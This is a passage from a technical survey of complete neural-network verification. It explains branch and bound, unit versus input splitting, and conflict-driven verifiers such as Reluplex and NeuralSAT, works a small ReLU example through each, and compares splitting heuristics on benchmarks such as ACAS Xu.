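A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so it can start the record at 0. It discards a part as soon as the part's lower bound is positive, and it stops with a counterexample if it finds an input whose output is zero or less. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

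This description leaves three choices open: the search order, the splitting rule and the bounding method.

Search order matters only for finding counterexamples. If the property is true, the verifier must eventually discard every subproblem, and it can discard each one only by using that subproblem's own bound. A good order helps when the property is false, because finding a counterexample early saves the rest of the work. Bunel and colleagues' implementation picks the subproblem with the lowest bound and samples random inputs to look for counterexamples.

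A verifier commonly splits in one of two ways: it cuts the input box in two along one coordinate, or it treats the two phases of an unstable unit separately. A phase split adds the constraint z ≤ 0 and sets h = 0 in the inactive part, and adds z ≥ 0 and sets h = z in the active part, so a straight line replaces the unit's triangle in each. Cutting the input box affects the triangles indirectly, by narrowing the pre-activation bounds in every layer, so the triangles shrink and some units become stable. Several phase splits can contradict one another and produce an empty part, which input cuts never do.

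The bounding method can be any relaxation. A tighter one discards parts earlier but takes longer on each part.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents the same loop with three replaceable procedures, for selecting, bounding and splitting, and then adapts it to bound the probability that a network's output is unsafe when its inputs are random. Its basic version for ordinary verification refutes a property only when an upper bound shows that the output is negative on an entire part of the input region. Running the network on single inputs, as Bunel and colleagues do, can refute the property earlier, since one input that violates it is enough.

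### The example after one split

The example from the previous section is y = relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x) for x between −4 and 4, and the property to verify is y > −2. Without splitting, the triangle relaxation gave a lower bound of −2.5.

Suppose the verifier splits on unit 3, relu(x). In the inactive part, x ≤ 0 and h₃ = 0, so y = h₁ + 2h₂ and the bound is 0. In the active part, x ≥ 0 and h₃ = x. The lower sides of the other two triangles then give

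y ≥ 2·relu(x − 1) − x,

which is smallest at x = 1, where it equals −1. Both bounds are above −2, so one split proves the property. Running the network at x = 1 also gives −1, so the same split finds the exact minimum.

Splitting on unit 2, relu(x − 1), divides the interval at x = 1. The new lower bound on y depends on whether the verifier recomputes the bounds of the other units. In the part where x ≤ 1, the old bounds for unit 3 are −4 and 4, so its upper line is still (x + 4)/2. This line allows h₃ to be as large as 2.5 at x = 1, and the lower bound on y remains −2.5. With recomputed bounds of −4 and 1, the upper line becomes (x + 4)/5, so h₃ is at most 1 at x = 1 and the lower bound on y rises to −1. In the part where x ≥ 1, the old bounds again give a lower bound of −2.5. Recomputing shows that unit 1 is inactive and unit 3 is active, so y = x − 2, which is at least −1.

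| First split on | Parts | Old bounds kept | Bounds recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, relu(−x) | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 | −2 and −2.5 | 0 and −1 |
| Unit 2, relu(x − 1) | x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 | −2.5 and −2.5 | −1 and −1 |
| Unit 3, relu(x) | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 |

Any first split proves the property if the verifier recomputes the bounds, but only a split on unit 3 does if it keeps the old ones. Unit 3 is the only unit with a negative weight, so it is the only one whose upper line, which depends on l and u, enters the bound on y. With the old bounds, splitting on units 1, 2 and 3 in that order would produce seven leaves out of a possible eight, instead of two.

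Recomputing takes extra computation because it requires solving a bounding problem for every unit in every part. Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing made the bounds much tighter as the input region shrank, especially on the deeper ACAS Xu networks. In the longer version of their work, they add that updating only some of the layers is sometimes enough.

### Why the splitting ends

Suppose that k units are unstable at the start. Each split fixes the phase of one of them, so no path through the tree has more than k splits, and the tree has at most 2^k leaves. At a leaf, every unit has a known phase and no triangles remain. The linear program there contains the exact equations of the network, so its minimum is the true minimum over that part. If the minimum is positive, or if the constraints contradict each other, the verifier discards the leaf. If the minimum is zero or less, the solution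 is a real counterexample. This argument does not depend on the size of the margin.

The argument requires the bounding method to use the constraints that the splits add. At the leaf of the example where unit 3 is active and the other two are inactive, y = −x and the splits restrict x to values between 0 and 1, so the minimum is −1. A method that substitutes the phases but minimises −x over the original interval gets −4, and it cannot tighten this bound by further splitting because no unit is left to split.

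Cutting the input is different, because a box can always be cut again. Whether the process ends depends on how quickly the bounds improve as the boxes shrink. In interval arithmetic, a linear layer multiplies the largest interval width by at most the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one of its units, and a ReLU never widens an interval. Let K be the product of these sums over all layers. On a box whose sides have length w or less, the output interval is at most Kw wide, so its lower end is at most Kw below the true minimum. If the property is true, the verifier can discard every box with Kw smaller than the margin by which it holds.

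In the example, the sums are 1 for the hidden layer and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the output, so K = 4. The margin is 1, so pieces of length 1/8 are certainly short enough, and there are 64 of them. Bisection actually needs only six, because it cuts further only where the bound is too low:

| Piece | Bound on y from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|
| −4 to 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | −1 |
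| 2 to 3 | −1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 |

With d inputs, the number of boxes guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to (K/margin)^d, so splitting the input takes a lot of computation when the margin is small or there are many inputs.

Branch and bound also gives an answer for a false property if the network violates it by a nonzero amount. The output is continuous, so it stays negative in a neighbourhood of the worst input. Once a box fits inside that neighbourhood, any input from the box is a counterexample.

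With no margin, the process may never end. For example, the property y ≥ −1 is true but holds with equality at x = 1. On a piece from 1 to 1 + w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which is below −1 for every w > 0. No counterexample exists either, so the verifier keeps cutting forever. Boetius and colleagues call input bisection with interval arithmetic complete, but this example shows that this holds only if the margin is nonzero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, treats termination as a separate requirement. In its terms, a complete solver never answers "unknown", and a terminating solver always finishes in a finite number of steps.

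### Five verifiers in the same terms

Reluplex looks least like branch and bound. Katz and colleagues built it by extending the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and embedded it in a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver looks for a way to satisfy a logical formula and passes the arithmetic to a specialised component.

Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by two variables, z and h, and gives every variable a provisional value. These values may violate some constraints, which Reluplex repairs one at a time, starting with the linear ones. If no values satisfy the linear constraints, the subproblem contains no counterexample. Once the linear constraints hold, Reluplex looks for a unit where h differs from relu(z) and changes one of the two, which may violate a linear constraint again. If every constraint holds, the values describe a counterexample.

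In the example, a counterexample would have y ≤ −2. The values x = 1, h₁ = h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 4 satisfy the linear constraints, but h₃ should be 1. Lowering it to 1 raises y from −4 to −1, which violates y ≤ −2. Raising it to 2 satisfies y ≤ −2 but violates the unit's ReLU constraint again. No sequence of repairs can succeed because the property is true. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit and splits on the unit's phases when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. After a split on unit 3, neither of the two linear problems has a solution, which proves the property.

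In branch-and-bound terms, the relaxed linear problem provides the lower bound, and the repairs search for an input with a low enough output. The tree can be far smaller than the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10 percent of the units, tighter bounds often settled all the others. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network. The deepest chain of nested splits was 47 splits long on average, although each network has 300 units.

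Planet assigns phases to the units one at a time. After each assignment, it checks whether the phases chosen so far still allow a violation of the property. This check uses the triangle relaxation, which is built once for the whole region, so Planet corresponds to the column of old bounds in the table of first splits. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet has no rule for choosing the next unit, and it reports a counterexample only after assigning every phase.

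A mixed-integer solver is a branch-and-bound program. In the big-M encoding, splitting on δ = 0 or δ = 1 is the same as splitting on the unit's phases. The solver relaxes the remaining δ variables, so its lower bound is that of the triangle relaxation. Because l and u are constants in the encoding, the bound in the example stays at −2.5 after a split on unit 2 unless the solver tightens l and u itself. Bunel and colleagues ask how much a program written specifically for neural networks can gain over a general-purpose solver.

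ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues, cuts the input box along the coordinate with the most influence on the output, which it estimates from gradients. Its bounding method, symbolic interval propagation, carries linear formulas in the input through the network instead of numbers. In the example, on the piece from 2 to 4, the formulas for units 2 and 3 are x − 1 and x, so the output is 2(x − 1) − x = x − 2, with a minimum of 0. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2·1 − 4 = −2 on the same piece. Neurify, a later verifier by the same group, also ranks its options by gradients, but splits on units and computes its bounds with a linear-programming solver.

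| Verifier | Search order | Splits on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Set by the SMT solver, no known priority | Phases of a unit after five repairs | Linear program with h ≥ z, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ u |
| Planet | Enumerates all parts | Phases of a unit, no priority | Triangle relaxation, built once |
| Mixed-integer solver | Set by the solver | δ, which is the phase of a unit | Linear program with δ between 0 and 1 |
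| ReluVal | Enumerates all parts | An input coordinate, by gradient | Symbolic interval propagation |
| Neurify | Enumerates all parts | Phases of a unit, by gradient | Linear program |

The entries for ReluVal and Neurify follow Bunel and colleagues' account. The table also shows combinations that nobody had tried, such as splitting the input domain and rebuilding the triangle relaxation for each part.

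Later verifiers have kept the same form. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) notes that the four best tools in the field's 2022 competition (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, VeriNet and nnenum) all combine a relaxation with splitting on units, and add fast methods for easy problems.

### Learning from failed branches

In plain branch and bound, discarding a part gives no information about the others. When a branch fails in an SMT solver, the solver usually works out which earlier decisions caused the failure, a step called conflict analysis. Bunel and colleagues mention that Reluplex and Planet both use it for extra pruning, but their own algorithm does not include it.

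Reluplex uses back-jumping. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search eight splits deep when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. If split 5 caused this contradiction, splits 6, 7 and 8 did not contribute to it, and Reluplex can undo all three at once. Plain branch and bound would try their remaining alternatives one by one, although none can remove the contradiction.

Clause learning goes further by recording the reason for a contradiction. In the running example, an active unit 2 means x ≥ 1, which makes unit 3 active too, so unit 2 cannot be active while unit 3 is inactive. A solver can record this as the clause "unit 2 is inactive or unit 3 is active". Without the clause, a verifier that has already split on ten unrelated units in a larger network may have to rediscover the same contradiction in each of up to 2^10 = 1,024 branches.

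NeuralSAT, the verifier of Duong and colleagues, is built around this idea. It uses one true-or-false variable per unit to represent the phase, and it runs the following loop:

- Decide: choose a unit and a phase for it.
- Propagate: find clauses that leave only one option open and apply them.
- Deduce: use a relaxation and a linear program to check whether a violation is still possible, and settle any units that have become stable.
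- Analyse: if no violation is possible, learn a clause that excludes this combination of phases, and go back to an earlier decision.

The loop comes from DPLL, an algorithm for logic problems from the early 1960s. NeuralSAT also restarts the search occasionally, dropping all decisions but keeping the clauses it has learned. A restart would be pointless in plain branch and bound, because the verifier would lose all its work. When a solver learns clauses, the order of the search matters even for a true property, because it determines which clauses the solver learns first.

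Duong and colleagues illustrate the loop on a network with two inputs and two hidden units, where the goal is to prove that the output is never positive. The first upper bound on the output is 1, so NeuralSAT sets the second unit to inactive. The bound falls to −1, which rules out a violation, and NeuralSAT learns a clause requiring this unit to be active. The first unit must then be active too, and the linear program has no solution. In this small case the learned clause only selects the other half of the split, so the run matches branch and bound with a single split.

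On one challenging benchmark, Duong and colleagues report that clause learning together with restarts increased the number of problems solved by 53 percent. This gain was measured mainly on problems that NeuralSAT's developers selected as hard. On the competition's benchmarks, NeuralSAT still came second to α,β-CROWN, though it lacked the fast methods for easy problems that other tools have. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) builds another verifier, VeriStable, from the same components.

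Duong and colleagues argue that the older tools Reluplex and Planet lost the benefits of clause learning because both moved the case distinctions out of the logical formula and into the arithmetic component. Bunel and colleagues, however, say that both tools find combinations of splits that cannot work. For Reluplex, the two accounts are compatible, since back-jumping is a form of conflict analysis that records no clause.

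Clause learning can still fit the common form if the subproblems share a store of facts. In the mixed-integer encoding, the clause about units 2 and 3 is the inequality δ₃ ≥ δ₂, which the verifier can add to every remaining linear program. But the bound on one part then depends on what the verifier learned in others, so the three choices are no longer independent.

### Propagating exact sets

Another family of verifiers directly computes the set of all outputs. These verifiers pass the whole input region through the network layer by layer, then check whether the resulting set contains a forbidden output.

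The usual representation is a star set, which consists of all points c + Gα whose parameter vector α satisfies some linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. A linear layer replaces c with Wc + b and G with WG and leaves the inequalities unchanged, so this step is exact and takes little computation. At an unstable ReLU unit, the verifier cuts the set along the hyperplane where the unit's input z is zero. It leaves the piece with z ≥ 0 unchanged and sets the unit's value to zero in the other piece. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the exact method of Tran and colleagues maintains a union of star sets, while their approximate method encloses all the reachable values in a single star set.

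In the example, unit 1 cuts the interval at x = 0, and unit 2 cuts the right-hand piece at x = 1. Unit 3 needs no further cut. The result is three pieces:

| Piece | Output formula | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −4 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x | 0 to 4 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −x | −1 to 0 |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 4 | x − 2 | −1 to 2 |

None of these sets reaches −2, so the property holds.

Each cut is a phase split, and each final piece is a leaf. However, the method splits units in layer order and checks a piece against the property only at the output, so it cannot discard a piece that is already safe partway through the network. In effect, it branches without bounding. Branch and bound proved the same property with two parts because the bound proved the property where unit 3 is active before the phase of unit 2 was known.

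In return, the verifier obtains the exact range of outputs, here −1 to 4, and not just an answer about one property. This is useful when a network controls a physical system and its output affects its next input. The tool *NNV* (2020) uses star sets for such systems partly because the system's state and the network's output share the same parameters α, which preserves the relationship between them. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) applies the approach to checking whether two networks behave alike. It describes handling an unstable unit either by cutting the set or by replacing the ReLU with an over-approximation and keeping one set.

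The verifier nnenum combines set propagation with bounding. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), its core method is reachability analysis with star sets, but it uses several levels of abstraction and remains complete. The coarser levels include zonotopes, which are symmetric sets whose extreme values follow from a formula without a linear program, and, since 2024, single lower and upper lines as in DeepPoly and CROWN. If a coarse set that encloses all the outputs of a piece avoids the forbidden region, the piece is safe and needs no more cuts. This check is a bounding step, which is why Duong and colleagues can count nnenum among the branch-and-bound tools even though its central operation is set propagation.

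### Other ways to classify verifiers

Liu and colleagues sort verifiers by type of analysis. Reachability methods propagate sets through the layers, optimisation methods search for a violation with the network as a constraint, and search methods explore cases, usually combined with reachability or optimisation.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reachability | ExactReach, NNV, ERAN |
| Optimisation | MIPVerify, NSVerify, the dual methods |
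| Search with reachability | ReluVal, Neurify, nnenum, CROWN |
| Search with optimisation | Reluplex, Planet, Marabou, the algorithms of Bunel and colleagues |

The survey lists branch and bound as one entry among many. It covers more than the scheme of Bunel and colleagues, which includes incomplete methods only as possible bounding methods. But it also puts tools that perform the same computation in different categories. It classes MIPVerify as optimisation and Planet as search, although both split on phases and compute bounds with a linear program. The difference is that MIPVerify leaves the splitting to a commercial solver, while Planet does it within the verifier. The three choices in the scheme better explain why one tool needs fewer subproblems than another, but the survey's categories are more useful for finding a tool that returns the full set of outputs.

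*ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games* (Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, 2025) proves that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a game between two players, Max and Min. The game runs backward from the output to the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops and receives 0, or collects the bias and continues to a unit one layer closer to the input. That unit is chosen at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight, and the turn passes to the other player if the weight is negative. The sum of the absolute weights multiplies all later rewards. When the game reaches an input coordinate, the player whose turn it is receives its value, with a minus sign if that player is Min.

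For the running example, leave out the ReLU that their construction puts on the output. The absolute weights add up to 4, so the play moves to unit 1 with probability 1/4, to unit 2 with probability 1/2 and to unit 3 with probability 1/4. Max decides at units 1 and 2, and Min decides at unit 3 because its weight is negative. The value of the game is

4·[¼·max(0, −x) + ½·max(0, x − 1) + ¼·min(0, −x)],

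which is y. At x = 1, Max stops at unit 1 and gets 0 either way at unit 2, while Min continues at unit 3, and the value is −1. Stopping corresponds to the inactive phase and continuing to the active one, so every linear piece of the network belongs to one pair of optimal policies.

The game gives a lower and an upper bound on the output over a box, but Gaubert and Vlassopoulos point out that these are the same bounds as those from interval arithmetic, which analyses the network as a program with one interval per variable. For the example, the bounds are again −4 and 10. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos leave the extension to tighter kinds of sets for later work.

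If Max fixes a policy and Min responds optimally, the outcome is at most the network's true output, and the inputs for which the outcome reaches a given threshold form a polyhedron. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove that the polyhedra of all Max's policies together cover exactly the inputs where the network's output reaches the threshold. A set of policies whose polyhedra cover the whole input region therefore proves that the output reaches the threshold throughout that region.

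Two policies are enough to prove the property in the example. If Max stops at both units, the outcome is −relu(x), which is above −2 for every x < 2. If Max stops at unit 1 and continues at unit 2, the outcome is 2(x − 1) − relu(x), which is above −2 for every x > 0. The two ranges cover the interval from −4 to 4, so the property holds. In terms of linear bound propagation, a policy replaces each of Max's units with a lower line of slope 0 or 1 and keeps Min's unit exact.

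The resulting proof has two overlapping parts, and no branch-and-bound run with phase splits produces exactly these two parts. However, the theorem gives no method for finding a small set of policies, and the number of policies doubles with each unit where Max decides.

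## Choosing what to split, and what the first comparisons found

When the old bounds were kept, the running example needed either two parts or seven, depending on the order of the splits. A trained network can have thousands of candidate splits, and a useless one near the top of the tree roughly doubles the work below it.

### Input cuts and phase splits

*Closing the Loop* (2026), on networks that control physical systems, still sorts all splits into input cuts and phase splits. An input cut leaves a smaller box, so any bounding method made for boxes still works. Bunel and colleagues point out that a phase split, unlike an input cut, may leave the bounds of earlier layers unchanged. For a unit deep in the network, z ≥ 0 constrains all the inputs together and seldom narrows the range of any single one.

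Cutting input ranges becomes less effective when a network has many inputs. Halving each of the five input ranges of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so halving each range once gives 2^784 boxes, while halving only one barely narrows the range of most pre-activations. A large image network may also have thousands of unstable units, and a verifier that only cuts inputs never splits on any of them. Verifiers now commonly split on units, according to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

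### Choosing an input cut

The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Bunel and colleagues call the method that uses it BaB. The rule takes almost no computation, but it ignores how much each input affects the output. Suppose the running example has a second input v between −5 and 5, and its output is y + v/100. The property "output above −2" is still true, because the minimum output is −1.05. The rule splits v first, because its range has length 10 and that of x has length 8, even though v changes the output by at most 0.05 in either direction.

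Their smart branching rule, BaBSB, scores a cut along each input and makes the cut with the highest score. To score a cut, it halves that input's range and bounds the output on both halves with Wong and Kolter's backward pass. The score is the lower of the two bounds, since the property has to hold in both halves.

| Cut | Bounds on the two halves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| v at 0 | −3.80 and −3.75 | −3.80 |
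| x at 0 | −0.05 and −1.55 | −1.55 |

BaBSB therefore cuts x. Here even these quickly computed bounds prove the property, but usually they only rank the cuts. After choosing a cut, the verifier solves linear programs to recompute every pre-activation bound and then the output bound. With d inputs, the ranking takes at least 2d backward passes per decision.

### Scoring the units

Trying every phase split in the same way would take up to two backward passes per unstable unit. BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues added in the 2020 journal version of their work, gets a rough score for all the units from a single pass. Let w be the coefficient of a unit's output when the backward pass reaches it, b the unit's bias, and r = u/(u − l) the slope of both its lines in Wong and Kolter's relaxation. In this notation, the score is the absolute value of

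min(−r·w·b, (1 − r)·w·b) + relu(−w)·(−lu)/(u − l).

The first term estimates how the split changes the bias's contribution to the bound. That contribution is r·w·b when the unit is relaxed, w·b when it is fixed as active, and zero when it is fixed as inactive. The minimum takes the worse of the two changes. For a unit with a negative coefficient, the second term adds the relaxation error that the split removes, which is the triangle's height at z = 0 times the size of the coefficient.

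| Unit | w | b | r | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, relu(−x) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, relu(x − 1) | 2 | −1 | 3/8 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 3, relu(x) | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

BaBSR splits on unit 3, the only first split that proves the property without recomputing bounds. Its estimate is crude, though. For unit 2, the first term of the score predicts that the constant in the bound will fall by 1.25 in one part, but the absolute value counts this loss as a gain.

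The score also ignores every effect on other units. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that the two terms usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar sizes. They found two situations where the score misleads. Splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each unit depends on only a few inputs, often improve the final bound only slightly, so BaBSR leaves that layer until the other scores are small. When all the scores are close to zero, they are no longer useful, and the verifier should switch to another rule, such as a random choice that favours the less sparse layers.

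BaBSR also saves time when computing bounds. It computes each pre-activation bound twice, by interval arithmetic and by Wong and Kolter's pass, and keeps the tighter result. It solves a linear program only for the output. A variant called BaBSRL also solves linear programs for the layer just before the chosen unit.

### The comparison of 2018

Bunel and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of complete verifiers in 2018. Each run had one processor core, two hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. A method received credit for refuting a property only if it returned an input that violated the property.

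| Test set | Properties | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 inputs, a layer of 40 units, max-pooling, a layer of 19 units |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 inputs, six layers of 50 units |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 inputs, 2 to 7 layers of 10 to 100 units |

The CollisionDetection network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Its properties come from a binary search for the largest region in which the prediction stays the same, so some of them are only barely true or barely false. An ACAS Xu network gives each of five manoeuvres a score, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score. The properties specify conditions the scores should meet in various encounters.

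PCAMNIST is a synthetic set of problems. Its networks decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from the digit's first few principal components. The property limits how far the "odd" score may exceed the "even" score. By changing this limit, Bunel and colleagues could make the property true or false by any margin they wanted. The base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 units, and each of the other problems changes one parameter.

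The established methods were Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer encoding. The commercial solver Gurobi solved the encoding, using pre-activation bounds from Planet's relaxation. Bunel and colleagues added BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB, which splits on the first unstable unit in the earliest layer that has one.

On CollisionDetection, most methods solved every property in about ten seconds, though reluBaB was much slower. The methods differed more on ACAS Xu, where Reluplex did best among the established ones, solving 149 of 188 properties (79.26 percent) in two hours. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40 percent) within one hour, and it reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. On PCAMNIST, no method solved more than half of the problems. The methods mostly slowed down on the same problems, which suggests that the difficulty came from the problems rather than from any particular solver.

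The absolute times are now mainly of historical interest, and the comparison was not quite even. Reluplex and Planet used the linear-programming solver GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi, which may be faster, as Bunel and colleagues warn in the journal version. But Reluplex and Planet were written in C++, and the new methods in Python, which is generally slower.

### Fewer subproblems at a higher price

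BaBSB performed best on ACAS Xu, although it spent far longer on each subproblem than the established methods. The right-hand column below estimates how many subproblems each method could process in two hours, based on the average time per subproblem that Bunel and colleagues measured.

| Method | Average time per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
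| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| Mixed-integer solver | 0.017 s | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |

Planet could examine about 1,200 subproblems in the time BaBSB took for one, but it solved fewer properties. BaBSB's tighter bounds let it discard large parts of the region early, so it skipped most of the subproblems that Planet worked through.

BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose which input to cut. On a subset of 20 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB's rule reduced the number of subproblems by about a factor of ten. BaB and reluBaB both recompute all their bounds, but BaB cuts inputs and reluBaB splits on units. They performed almost equally well, so cutting inputs did not help much by itself. It helped indirectly, because it kept every subproblem a box, which let BaBSB use Wong and Kolter's pass to rank the cuts.

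The third pair is reluBaB and Planet. Both split on units and use the triangle relaxation, but reluBaB rebuilds the relaxation for every subproblem. It solved far more properties, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the recomputed bounds. This comparison is less clean than the other two because reluBaB also samples inputs in search of counterexamples. Planet has no such search and refuted none of the false ACAS Xu properties, so the bounds probably don't explain the whole gap.

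### Convolutional networks

The 2020 journal version tests the same methods on image networks, where the ranking changes. The main network classifies digits from 784-pixel images and has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with 4,804 ReLU units. It was trained with Wong and Kolter's robust method. A reduced version has 1,226 units. Each property requires the label to stay the same when each pixel changes by at most ε. The main network has 1,000 properties, with ε from 0.14 to 0.175, and the reduced one has 1,200, with ε from 0.11 to 0.14.

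Bunel and colleagues first ran every method for 100 seconds on easy properties, which the mixed-integer solver could settle within that time. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB solved none of them. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than the mixed-integer solver. With 784 inputs, BaBSB needs at least 1,568 backward passes to choose one cut, while BaBSR scores all the units in a single pass.

Recomputing every bound helped on ACAS Xu, but here it severely slowed reluBaB, which had the tightest bounds of all the methods that split on units. Even on the reduced network, computing two bounds for each of 1,226 units requires solving up to 2,452 linear programs per subproblem. Bunel and colleagues conclude that, with limited computing resources, a good splitting rule may help more than a tighter relaxation.

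Only BaBSR, the mixed-integer solver and ERAN (a verifier from ETH Zurich) were run on the full set, with one hour per property. BaBSR did best overall. On the main network it clearly beat the mixed-integer solver, most of all at finding counterexamples. On the reduced network it was ahead on easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. Runs on the reduced network get much further down the tree, because a linear program takes only 0.17 seconds there, compared with more than 5 seconds on the main network.

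They also built networks on which BaBSR's score should fail. Each TwinStream network feeds the same input to two identical copies of a random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a constant m. The output is therefore always m, so the property "output above 0" is true with margin m. A verifier that relaxes each unit separately cannot easily detect that the copies cancel. Fixing the phase of one unit also fixes that of its twin, but BaBSR's score is computed as if a split changed nothing else.

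The mixed-integer solver did best on these networks and the two input-cutting methods did worst. Among the methods that split on units, BaBSRL beat both BaBSR, whose bounds were too loose, and reluBaB, whose bounds took too long to compute. These networks have random weights, so trained networks may behave differently.

### Trying a few splits before choosing one

BaBSB computes bounds for every possible split, while BaBSR relies on scores alone. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), computes bounds only for a shortlist. It uses quick scores like BaBSR's to pick the most promising units in each layer, then bounds both parts of each candidate split. It favours splits that improve the bound in both parts, which keeps the tree balanced. The extra computation is small compared with bounding a subproblem,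 which already takes many passes through the network.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FSB as the standard rule in α,β-CROWN and extends it. The extended method simulates a split on each shortlisted unit, then simulates a second split inside each part before scoring the candidate. Because this takes a lot of computation, the method does it only near the top of the tree and then returns to an ordinary rule.

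One of their scores is pq/(p + q + 1), where p and q are the numbers of units that become stable in each part of the split. If two splits each stabilise ten units in total, one that stabilises 5 in each part scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises 9 and 1 scores about 0.8.

The simulated splits can also fix a unit's phase permanently. For example, Wong and Kolter's pass gives a lower bound of −0.75 for the later unit with pre-activation y + 3 from the section on bounds, so the unit looks unstable. After a simulated split on unit 3, the same pass gives lower bounds of 3 in one part and 1.5 in the other. Both are positive, so the unit is active everywhere, whichever split the verifier finally makes.

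Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that runs on ordinary processors. They combined it with BaBSR and with Pseudo-Impact, Marabou's own rule, which favours splits that are expected to most reduce the violation of the ReLU constraints. The table gives the number of properties solved within 30 minutes. NAP properties cover broad regions defined by patterns of active units, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. The other rows are for digit classifiers.

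| Test set | Properties | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-Impact | Pseudo-Impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The headline gain of 57 percent comes from the first row. With other settings for the depth and the shortlist, the same method solved as few as 36 NAP properties. On the digit networks the difference was small, and in two cases lookahead solved fewer properties than the rule it extends. Lookahead helps most when the search is long. It cut the time for one hard NN4Sys property from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy NAP property from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

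In α,β-CROWN, where FSB was the baseline, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 image properties and FSB solved 617. On properties that needed branch and bound, lookahead's reported average speedup ranged from 15 to 24 percent across networks. The speedup is modest, but it appeared on every network tested and required no training.

### Learned splitting rules

The ranking of the fixed rules changes from one network to another. In Marabou, BaBSR solved 53 more properties than Pseudo-Impact on the smallest digit network but 35 fewer on the 2×256 network. A rule learned from earlier runs might adapt to each network.

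Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, which computes bounds for every candidate split before choosing one. Bunel and colleagues report in the journal version of their work that this rule had some success but took substantial resources to train. In the paper that introduced FSB, FSB was strongly competitive with a learned imitation of this kind, though it needs no training. Davis and colleagues note that learned rules usually depend on the distribution of problems in their training data.

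In a newer approach, Swisa and Katz (2025, *Learning to Split*) used reinforcement learning to train a splitting policy for Marabou. They used Double DQN, in which a network learns to estimate the long-term reward of each possible action. Each action is a choice of which unit to split and which phase to explore first. The policy receives each unit's bounds and its scores under several fixed rules, the search depth, and the number of unstable units left.

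The reward is a penalty for large subtrees. If k units are unstable when the policy makes a split, the subtree starting there can contain at most 2^k − 1 splits, and the penalty is the fraction of these that the verifier makes. With ten unstable units and 31 splits, the penalty is 31/1,023, or about 0.03. With 100 unstable units, even a million splits would give a penalty of only about 10^−24, so the reward barely distinguishes good splits from bad ones near the top of a large tree. For those splits, the policy probably relies on imitation, since Swisa and Katz first trained it on splits chosen by the fixed rules. They also had Pseudo-Impact make the first three splits in every run, whichever rule they were testing.

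All the tests used ACAS Xu networks. One policy handled the four standard safety properties across the 45 networks, and a separately trained policy handled robustness queries on a single network. Polarity, one of the fixed rules compared, splits units whose bounds are evenly balanced around zero first. Runs that reached the time limit count as one hour in the averages.

| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Safety: average time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Robustness: average time |
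|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
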